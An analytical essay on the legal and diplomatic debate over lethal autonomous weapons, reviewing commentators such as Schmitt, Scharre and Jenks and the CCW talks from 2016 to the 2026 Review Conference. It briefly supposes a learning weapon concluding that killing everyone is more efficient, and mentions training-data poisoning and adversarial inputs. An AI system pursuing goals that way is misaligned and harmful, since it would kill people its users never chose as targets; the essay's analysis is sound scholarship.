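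Schmitt first disputed the claim that autonomous weapons are bound to violate IHL. He argued that whether a weapon is unlawful by nature depends on its sensors, its munitions and where a military intends to use it. A machine programmed to attack any human in a city would be indiscriminate, but one that attacks warships with no civilian vessels nearby would not. He thought a weapon that hunts radars could also carry sensors that detect people in the area and make it hold its fire. This would partly solve the problem of the radar beside a hospital, although the sensors might miss patients behind a wall.

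Schmitt dealt with accountability briskly, arguing that a commander is responsible for the decision to launch the weapon into a particular environment, developers for designing a system meant to break the law, and the state for what its armed forces do. Human Rights Watch was worried about another case, in which everyone acts reasonably and the weapon does something nobody foresaw. *Making the Case* explains why the courts would struggle with it. A machine can't form criminal intent, so there may be no crime for which its commander could be held responsible as a superior. In the United States, victims would find it very hard to sue, because the law largely shields the government and its contractors.

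Schmitt's list doesn't close that gap for individuals. But the same gap exists when a guided missile hits a house because its electronics failed, and nobody wants to ban guided missiles for that reason. The objection is strong mainly if autonomous weapons would surprise their users much more often than other weapons do. That is likely for systems that learn and less likely for the Harpy.

Schmitt then used IHL to argue against the ban. IHL already forbids a commander to use an autonomous weapon when another feasible weapon would bring a similar advantage with less harm to civilians. By the same rule, he argued, a commander who has an autonomous weapon that would spare more civilians must use it, and a ban would take it away. The reasoning is sound, but it applies only if the weapon is available and is better, and it does not oblige a state to buy one. Schmitt expected that autonomous weapons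 would often outperform soldiers, who get frightened and confused, but he offered little evidence beyond mentioning pilots who crashed because they trusted their instincts over their instruments.

Although Schmitt called the focus on autonomy "a red herring", he conceded that it raised two serious difficulties. One is that judgments about proportionality can become outdated. Suppose a commander launches a circling weapon at six in the morning to destroy an anti-aircraft battery. Helicopters carrying troops are due to pass the battery at noon, so the commander decides that destroying it would justify up to three civilian deaths, and programs that limit into the weapon. At nine, headquarters cancels the flight. At ten, the weapon finds the battery in a village, detects two people next to it, and attacks. The sensors worked and the weapon stayed within its limit, but most of the reason for accepting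 those deaths had disappeared when the flight was cancelled.

Schmitt's answer was to program the weapons to attack only when the expected harm to civilians is little or none. With a limit of zero, the weapon in the village would not have fired. Human Rights Watch also holds that proportionality depends on conditions at the time of the attack, but it concludes that a human has to make the judgment then. Schmitt himself wrote that the weapons become less reliable on this point with time and distance from launch. Autonomy isn't a red herring here, because it allows so much time to pass between the last human decision and the strike.

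The other difficulty was that a very advanced learning system might learn the wrong lesson. Schmitt asked an expert whether a weapon could come to treat killing everyone as more efficient than picking out lawful targets. The expert said this wouldn't happen in the foreseeable future but couldn't rule it out as the technology improved, which gave Schmitt "great pause".

He also accepted that people would use autonomous weapons for war crimes, and asked whether the benefits would outweigh this. One benefit he suggested was stopping atrocities. When Iraqi forces used helicopters to slaughter Kurds and Marsh Arabs in 1991, autonomous aircraft could have policed the skies. But American and allied pilots later did this themselves, in no-fly zones over northern and southern Iraq. Governments lacked the will to intervene sooner, and autonomous aircraft wouldn't have changed that.

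Schmitt modeled most of his proposed limits on existing treaties. States could restrict how long a weapon stays active, as the CCW's rules on mines do, or keep autonomous weapons out of cities, much as another CCW protocol restricts incendiary weapons near civilians. They could control sales, as the Arms Trade Treaty does. He also suggested that a weapon might count as under meaningful human control if its users can easily recall it, if its programming narrowly limits what it may attack, or if its designers carefully control how and what it learns.

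In that last suggestion, Schmitt misstates the researchers' demand. He first quotes them correctly as opposing "offensive" weapons beyond meaningful human control, but here he says they want to ban "defensive" ones. His inference still holds, because the letter leaves room for offensive weapons that humans control.

Schmitt thought a ban premature and doubted that "the States that matter" would sign one, but he did not rule one out later. He never really answered the letter's main argument. The researchers feared mass production and an arms race, and he treated this largely as a fear that bad actors would break the law. Rules on how armies use a weapon don't limit how many are made. Only his limits on sales address that problem, and they would not stop a state from building its own weapons.

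Just Security returned to new weapons on November 20, 2015, in a miniseries on an ICRC report about the state of IHL. The ICRC was then somewhere between the two camps. At the April meeting it had urged states to consider international limits on autonomy, and it saw broad agreement on keeping humans in control of weapons' critical functions, but it had not joined the call for a ban.

### Scharre's reply

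Scharre answered Dunlap by name on November 14, 2017, in Just Security's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Policy-Making Amid Disruptive Technological Change*. He accepted that diplomats are bad at predicting technology. In 1868 they banned explosive projectiles under 400 grams, but armies now widely use tracer rounds and small grenades that break the rule. They also banned the use of projectiles to spread gas, so the German army released gas from canisters at Ypres in 1915. Scharre places that wording in the Hague rules of 1907, but it comes from a declaration of 1899. Navies soon ignored rules that required submarines to surface, where they were extremely vulnerable.

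Scharre drew a different lesson from this than Dunlap had. The 1868 ban achieved its purpose, since armies still don't use bullets meant to explode inside a person. The bans on biological weapons, on using the environment as a weapon and on blinding lasers have also lasted better than most. Scharre suggested this was because they focus on what a weapon is for and not on technical details. If he is right, diplomats can avoid Dunlap's snapshot problem by drafting bans carefully.

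The list is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program after it joined the 1972 ban, so good wording didn't guarantee compliance. Military usefulness may explain the record just as well as wording does, since few armies badly wanted blinding lasers, while every navy at war wanted its submarines to sink ships.

Scharre made usefulness one of his conditions for restraint. He argued that a weapon's horror has to outweigh its military value, states have to fear the consequences of using it, and the line between what is allowed and what isn't has to be clear. His best example is the Second World War. The rule on poison gas was simply not to use it, and European armies didn't use it against each other on the battlefield. The rule on bombing was less clear, because air forces could attack military targets but were supposed to spare civilians.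 After German planes hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin, and Hitler responded with the Blitz.

Autonomous weapons meet none of these conditions well. Militaries expect them to be useful. Fear of retaliation is a weak deterrent if nobody can tell from the wreckage whether a person chose the target. After three informal meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, states still hadn't agreed where to draw the line. The ban on blinding lasers isn't much help as a precedent, because those lasers cause a distinctive injury. An autonomous weapon kills with ordinary explosives, so a rule about intended harm couldn't distinguish it from other weapons.

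Scharre proposed to start with humans instead, by asking what role we would still want people to play in decisions to kill if we had all the technology we could imagine. A rule based on the answer wouldn't become outdated when machines improved. He had just described AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games and within three days beat an earlier champion program 100 games to zero, so he had reason to distrust arguments about what machines can't do. He worried about a society with no one who felt responsible for killing and "no one who slept uneasy at night". But he admitted that war might in some ways be better without humans, who commit atrocities as well as show mercy.

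### Which arguments survived

Dunlap's warning about timing seriously weakens the Campaign's prediction that machines will never be able to apply the law. Human Rights Watch conceded that nobody could prove the prediction, but argued for precaution because the weapons would be impossible to recall once they had spread. Dunlap was equally sure that states never loosen a ban. Each side was asking the other to accept the risk of an irreversible mistake, and the choice depends on which mistake would be worse.

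Schmitt is also right that autonomy is not unlawful in itself, so existing law has no good answer to the Greek delegate's question. But states don't need a legal basis to make new law. They can ban a weapon because they find it abhorrent, and Schmitt accepted that such reasons "have merit". So the lawyers' case doesn't weaken the moral objection, which doesn't depend on how well the machine performs.

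Dunlap's claim that the core principles are enough is wrong. Scharre pointed to the bombing of cities, which killed hundreds of thousands of civilians, as evidence that combatants stop following general principles in a long war. But that is partly a failure to obey the law, and combatants can disobey specific bans too. Schmitt's point about judgments going stale is a better reason to reject the claim, because the principle of proportionality doesn't set how many hours a commander may let a weapon circle, so someone has to write a rule that does.

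Human Rights Watch rejected partial limits in 2015 because it expected armies to stretch them. In *Robots Aren't Better Soldiers than Humans* (October 2020), it described a treaty to "prohibit and restrict" the weapons, which leaves room for limits like Schmitt's alongside a ban. Scholars took up Scharre's question about people. Heller (2023) criticized the idea of "the human" that opponents of the weapons rely on, and Schwarz and Renic defended those opponents in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025).

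## Reporting the move from informal talks to a formal expert group, 2016 to 2018

By 2016 both sides had made their case on a ban, and the CCW's parties had to decide whether to go beyond informal talks. Campaigners wanted a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the kind of formal body the parties had used to work on landmines, explosive remnants of war and cluster munitions. The parties could create one in December 2016 at the Fifth Review Conference, a meeting held every five years to review the treaty.

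Just Security covered the decision in three posts that Chris Jenks, a law professor at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, wrote or co-wrote that year. In 2016 Jenks published a law review article, with "Moral Panic" in its title, that criticized the call for a ban. The next year he went to work for the Pentagon's general counsel. While there he twice served on the US delegation to the GGE, according to the ICRC's biographical page *Chris Jenks*.

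### The April 2016 meeting

The third informal meeting ran from April 11 to 15, 2016, and drew 94 countries. Jenks and Chris Ford, then at the US Naval War College, summarized it on April 20 in Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016). They said they had attended but did not mention that the chair had invited them both to speak, which Wareham records. At the meeting, Ford recommended best practices for weapons reviews. Jenks urged delegates to focus on a weapon's "critical functions", meaning the selection and engagement of targets, and called attempts to measure levels of autonomy "unhelpful".

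Ford and Jenks organized the post around definitions, human control, accountability and weapons reviews, and credited Knuckey with identifying these four issues in 2014. They were mistaken about definitions and accountability, which weren't on Knuckey's list. The list had included ethics, but the post left it out, so readers wouldn't know that the 2016 meeting spent a whole morning on human rights and ethics, or that 15 states spoke in the discussion.

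Ford and Jenks reported that delegates argued less about how to define autonomy than about whether to define it at all. That is true but incomplete, since Wareham counted ten states that offered detailed definitions, a record. The United Kingdom wanted to reserve the term for a system that understands what a commander intends, which no weapon came close to doing. Its delegation also said it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define", although the same statement contained a definition. Switzerland proposed to cover any weapon that partly or fully replaces a human in tasks governed by IHL, which would include the Harpy and probably many air defense systems.

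India called the proposed definitions self-serving because they aimed to "prohibit or whitewash" the weapons. The British definition fits that criticism, since a ban based on it would have affected almost nothing in any country's arsenal. The Swiss definition fits it less well, because it was broad and Switzerland still thought a ban premature.

Ford and Jenks wrote that a majority of the parties had embraced the undefined term "meaningful human control". Wareham, who had good reason to report a majority, mentioned only "several speakers" in the opening debate. The Americans kept to "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the British introduced "intelligent partnership", in which autonomous systems assist a human. The meeting's final text speaks of "appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force", which keeps the American "appropriate" but replaces both "judgment" and "control"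 with the weaker "involvement". Michael Biontino, the German ambassador who chaired the meeting, called the wording a rapprochement between the American term and the campaigners'.

The discussion of accountability was the least productive. Ford and Jenks named ten states that wanted a clear framework for it, but most speakers used the word without explaining it. The discussion of weapons reviews was more productive because Belgium, Germany, Israel, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States described their own procedures. Ford and Jenks noted doubts about reviews only from China and India, which looks like an undercount. Wareham recorded that Zambia called reviews insufficient and that Brazil agreed with China, which had found "deficiencies" in reviews as "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms". India asked the most useful question of the session, which was how many weapons the reviewing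 states had ever rejected.

The biggest omission in Ford and Jenks's post is the growing support for a ban. Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua all endorsed one that week, bringing the Campaign's count of supporters to 14. Egypt, already a supporter, asked why it was so hard to ban the weapons in advance if everyone agreed that they did not exist yet.

Ford and Jenks were more reliable on the outcome. The meeting recommended that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" a group of governmental experts to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" related to lethal autonomous weapons systems. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, confirms that states agreed on the recommendations by consensus. Ford and Jenks wrote that the group would meet in 2017 and 2018, but states had postponed the decision on timing.

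They also reported that, in the closing session, a Russian representative warned that Russia might withdraw from the consensus if the GGE became more than a venue for discussion. Wareham's much longer account omits this warning and reports Russia's milder objection that more formal talks were "premature". Readers of Just Security therefore knew by April 2016 that Russia was the state most likely to obstruct a treaty, and that it might do so if the GGE went beyond discussion.

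### The Fifth Review Conference

On December 9, three days before the conference opened, Jenks outlined the possible outcomes in Just Security's *What to Expect from Next Week’s Fifth CCW Review Conference* (2016). He expected the parties to create a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), but noted that Russia alone could block it. In October, a Russian representative had expressed "major doubts" about such a group to a General Assembly committee. Jenks also thought the wording from April was so vague that states could interpret it to include or exclude almost anything.

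He then reported that under a new UN accounting system, states had to pay for a meeting before it took place instead of afterwards. At the end of November the CCW was about $163,000 short. Fifty-four states owed money, from $2.69 up to Brazil's $194,287.44, which was more than the entire shortfall.

The parties created the group on December 16, the last day of the conference. Jenks reported the decision on December 21 in Just Security's *CCW Review Conference* (2016), and the official record confirms nearly all of his account. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) gives the GGE ten days of meetings in 2017, names the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill as chair, and links the group to the April recommendations. The first session was set for April, or August if funding had not arrived by March 1, and the second for November.

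Jenks wrote that the parties reached consensus only because Russia "abstained". The final document doesn't record a vote or an abstention, so he presumably meant that Russia chose not to object. He also gave the number of parties as 121, but the document gives 123, the figure he had used on December 9.

Jenks correctly counted 16 states in favor of a ban, because he included only parties to the CCW. The Campaign's list had grown from 14 to 19 when Argentina, Guatemala, Panama, Peru and Venezuela joined the call during the conference. Three states on that list were not parties. Egypt had signed the treaty without ratifying it, and Ghana and Zimbabwe had done neither. Twelve of the 16 were Latin American, and Pakistan was the only nuclear power among them.

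### Why Jenks thought regulation unlikely

Jenks warned that anyone hoping for the GGE to produce binding rules would probably be disappointed, because the parties could have given it authority to negotiate but had not. He contrasted it with the GGE that had such authority and produced Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war (unexploded shells and bombs left by a conflict). He saw no consensus on LAWS except that talks should continue.

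The contrast is weaker than he made it. He dated Protocol V to 2006, when it entered into force, but the parties had adopted it in 2003. They had also started cautiously, as their experts spent 2002 discussing the problem and received a mandate to negotiate only at the end of that year. A vague first mandate therefore didn't rule out a treaty, provided that the major powers were willing to take the next step. Russia had said in advance that it was not willing to do so on LAWS.

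Jenks also argued that campaigners had damaged their own cause by talking about "fully autonomous" weapons. The term let them evoke future killer robots and ignore the autonomous weapons that roughly 30 countries had made or used since 1980. "LAWS aren't coming, they're here", he wrote. Campaigners then struggled to explain how the weapons they wanted to ban differed from those already in service, and the states that made and used such weapons had little reason to agree to more than talks.

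Jenks was right about the existing weapons, but he blamed only one side for the confusion. At the April meeting, at least 16 states, including Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, affirmed that LAWS did not exist. This suited governments with autonomous weapons in service, because it kept those weapons out of the talks. The British delegation said that existing highly automated weapons should not be discussed. The Campaign's definition in its review of the following year, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *2017* (2017), also rests on the selection and attack of targets, so it is very close to what Jenks wanted states to discuss.

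He also left out a contrary development, China's paper to the conference, which questioned whether existing law was adequate and supported a binding instrument. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots noted that China was the first permanent member of the Security Council to call for new law.

Even so, Jenks correctly predicted that the GGE would not recommend negotiations and that the parties would renew it for 2018. He also wondered whether campaigners might settle for rules on a narrower class of weapons, such as those designed mainly to target people. The ICRC made a similar proposal in 2021, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and limits on many of the others.

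### Unpaid dues and the first formal session

The GGE lost half of its first year's meetings. The CCW postponed the April 2017 session to August and then cancelled it, because states had not paid their dues and the UN needed the money 90 days before a meeting. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said this was "ostensibly" the reason, as if it suspected that some governments did not mind the delay. Jenks had put the cost of the two sessions at roughly $277,000, a trivial sum for 123 governments, so the suspicion isn't absurd. But unpaid dues had also threatened the Review Conference before the GGE existed.

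As a result, 19 months passed between the last informal meeting and the first formal one. Scharre wrote about the delay in *The Lethal Autonomous Weapons Governmental Meeting*, which Just Security published on November 9, 2017, four days before the GGE met. He argued that diplomacy was falling far behind the technology, even if the talks' formal status might seem like progress. Lethal robots had seemed a distant problem when the talks began in 2014. Since then, machines had beaten people at poker and Go, and the leading military powers had built AI into their plans. The United States had made robotics and autonomy central to its "Third Offset Strategy" for keeping a technological edge, China had published a national AI strategy, and Vladimir Putin had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Scharre inferred that it might become harder to persuade these states to accept restrictions,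 and the Russian and American record since then supports him.

His description of the technology is now dated. In 2017 AI was narrow, and each system could do only the task it was built or trained for. It learned well only with a clear goal and plenty of data. It was also brittle. When conditions changed, a system could go from "super-smart to super-dumb in an instant", because it did not understand the context of what it was doing. An adversary could poison its training data, or feed it false inputs too subtle for a human to notice, and nobody had an effective defense.

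"Narrow" no longer fits the best systems, since a single general-purpose model can now write software, interpret pictures and reason about the context of an unfamiliar task. Scharre allowed for this, writing that the limits might disappear fairly soon or last indefinitely. "Brittle" is still more accurate, because researchers keep finding inputs that make strong models fail, and an enemy in a war would look for them. His argument didn't depend on what machines could do in 2017. He thought states could eventually agree on reasonable guidelines if progress stopped, but that policy was hard to set because nobody knew what would be possible next. He took up that problem in the second part of the article.

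The Group of Governmental Experts met from November 13 to 17, 2017, with 91 states taking part. It concluded that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems, including any lethal autonomous weapons systems that states might develop, and that states remain responsible for the new weapons they deploy in armed conflict, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. The experts also agreed that their work should not hold back civilian research. A government could accept all of these conclusions whether it wanted to ban autonomous weapons or build them.

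Brazil, Iraq and Uganda called for a ban that month, which brought the Campaign's count of states supporting one to 22. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 states, wanted negotiations on prohibitions and regulations to begin soon. A week later the CCW's parties renewed the GGE's existing mandate and gave it another ten days of meetings in 2018.

### The 2018 sessions

Just Security may not have covered those ten days. Its tag page for autonomous weapons lists nothing between Scharre's second post of November 14, 2017 and a UN news round-up of March 29, 2019. But the site's tags are unreliable, so it could have published something under another heading. The autonomous weapons page omits Dunlap's 2015 post, and a second list, *Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, omits even Scharre's 2017 posts.

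In April 2018, Lawfare published a report explaining the GGE's origin and mandate and previewing the upcoming session. The report suited newcomers better than Jenks's posts, which assume some knowledge of UN procedure, but it once misnamed the treaty the Convention on Certain "Chemical" Weapons.

The provisional program for the session of April 9 to 13 gave three meetings to the characteristics of LAWS and two to human-machine interaction, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti joined the states calling for a ban, bringing the total to 26. China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, which would still let it develop and stockpile them. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected negotiations on new law.

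At the second session, from August 27 to 31, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument on meaningful human control. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed a move to new law. According to the United Nations record, the GGE had to adopt its report by consensus, so a single objection was enough to block the proposal.

The experts agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". They reaffirmed that international humanitarian law applies, and that humans stay responsible for decisions to use these weapons because accountability can't pass to a machine. Under the principles, states should review new weapons, consider the risk that terrorists might acquire them, and avoid describing the technology as if it were human. That last point is hard to reconcile with the British definition of 2016. The experts did not specify in the principles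 how much control a human must have, or over what, and after two years of formal talks they still had no agreed definition of the weapons.

### From 2019 to the Seventh Review Conference

In November 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed the principles, along with an eleventh on human-machine interaction. The talks then stalled over whether states were meeting "to discuss or to negotiate", a question Ford and Jenks had raised in April 2016. In December 2021 the GGE failed to agree on a way forward. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, said this was because a small group of states, including India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, used the consensus rule to block regulation. In 2023 the parties asked the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

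Supporters of a treaty also took the issue to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. A second passed in December 2024, by 166 votes to 3, and led to informal consultations in New York the following May. Russia voted against both. The United States voted for them, but in 2025 it joined Russia in opposing a third. The resolutions aren't binding, but the votes show how few governments openly opposed the effort.

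The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026, and Russia immediately delayed it in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By midweek, campaigners counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier counts of 14, 19 or 26, because a state can support a binding instrument that regulates the weapons without banning all of them.

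At the start of the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who favors a treaty, describes how the text changed. By Friday night, the "protocol" had become an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to that wording, and by half past three the draft used "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. Løvold blames both governments. He writes that the United States helped weaken the text earlier in the week, but names only Russia as objecting in those last hours.

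The new mandate, like the one Jenks described in 2016, does not mention negotiation. The instrument can become a binding protocol only if a later CCW meeting agrees to it by consensus.
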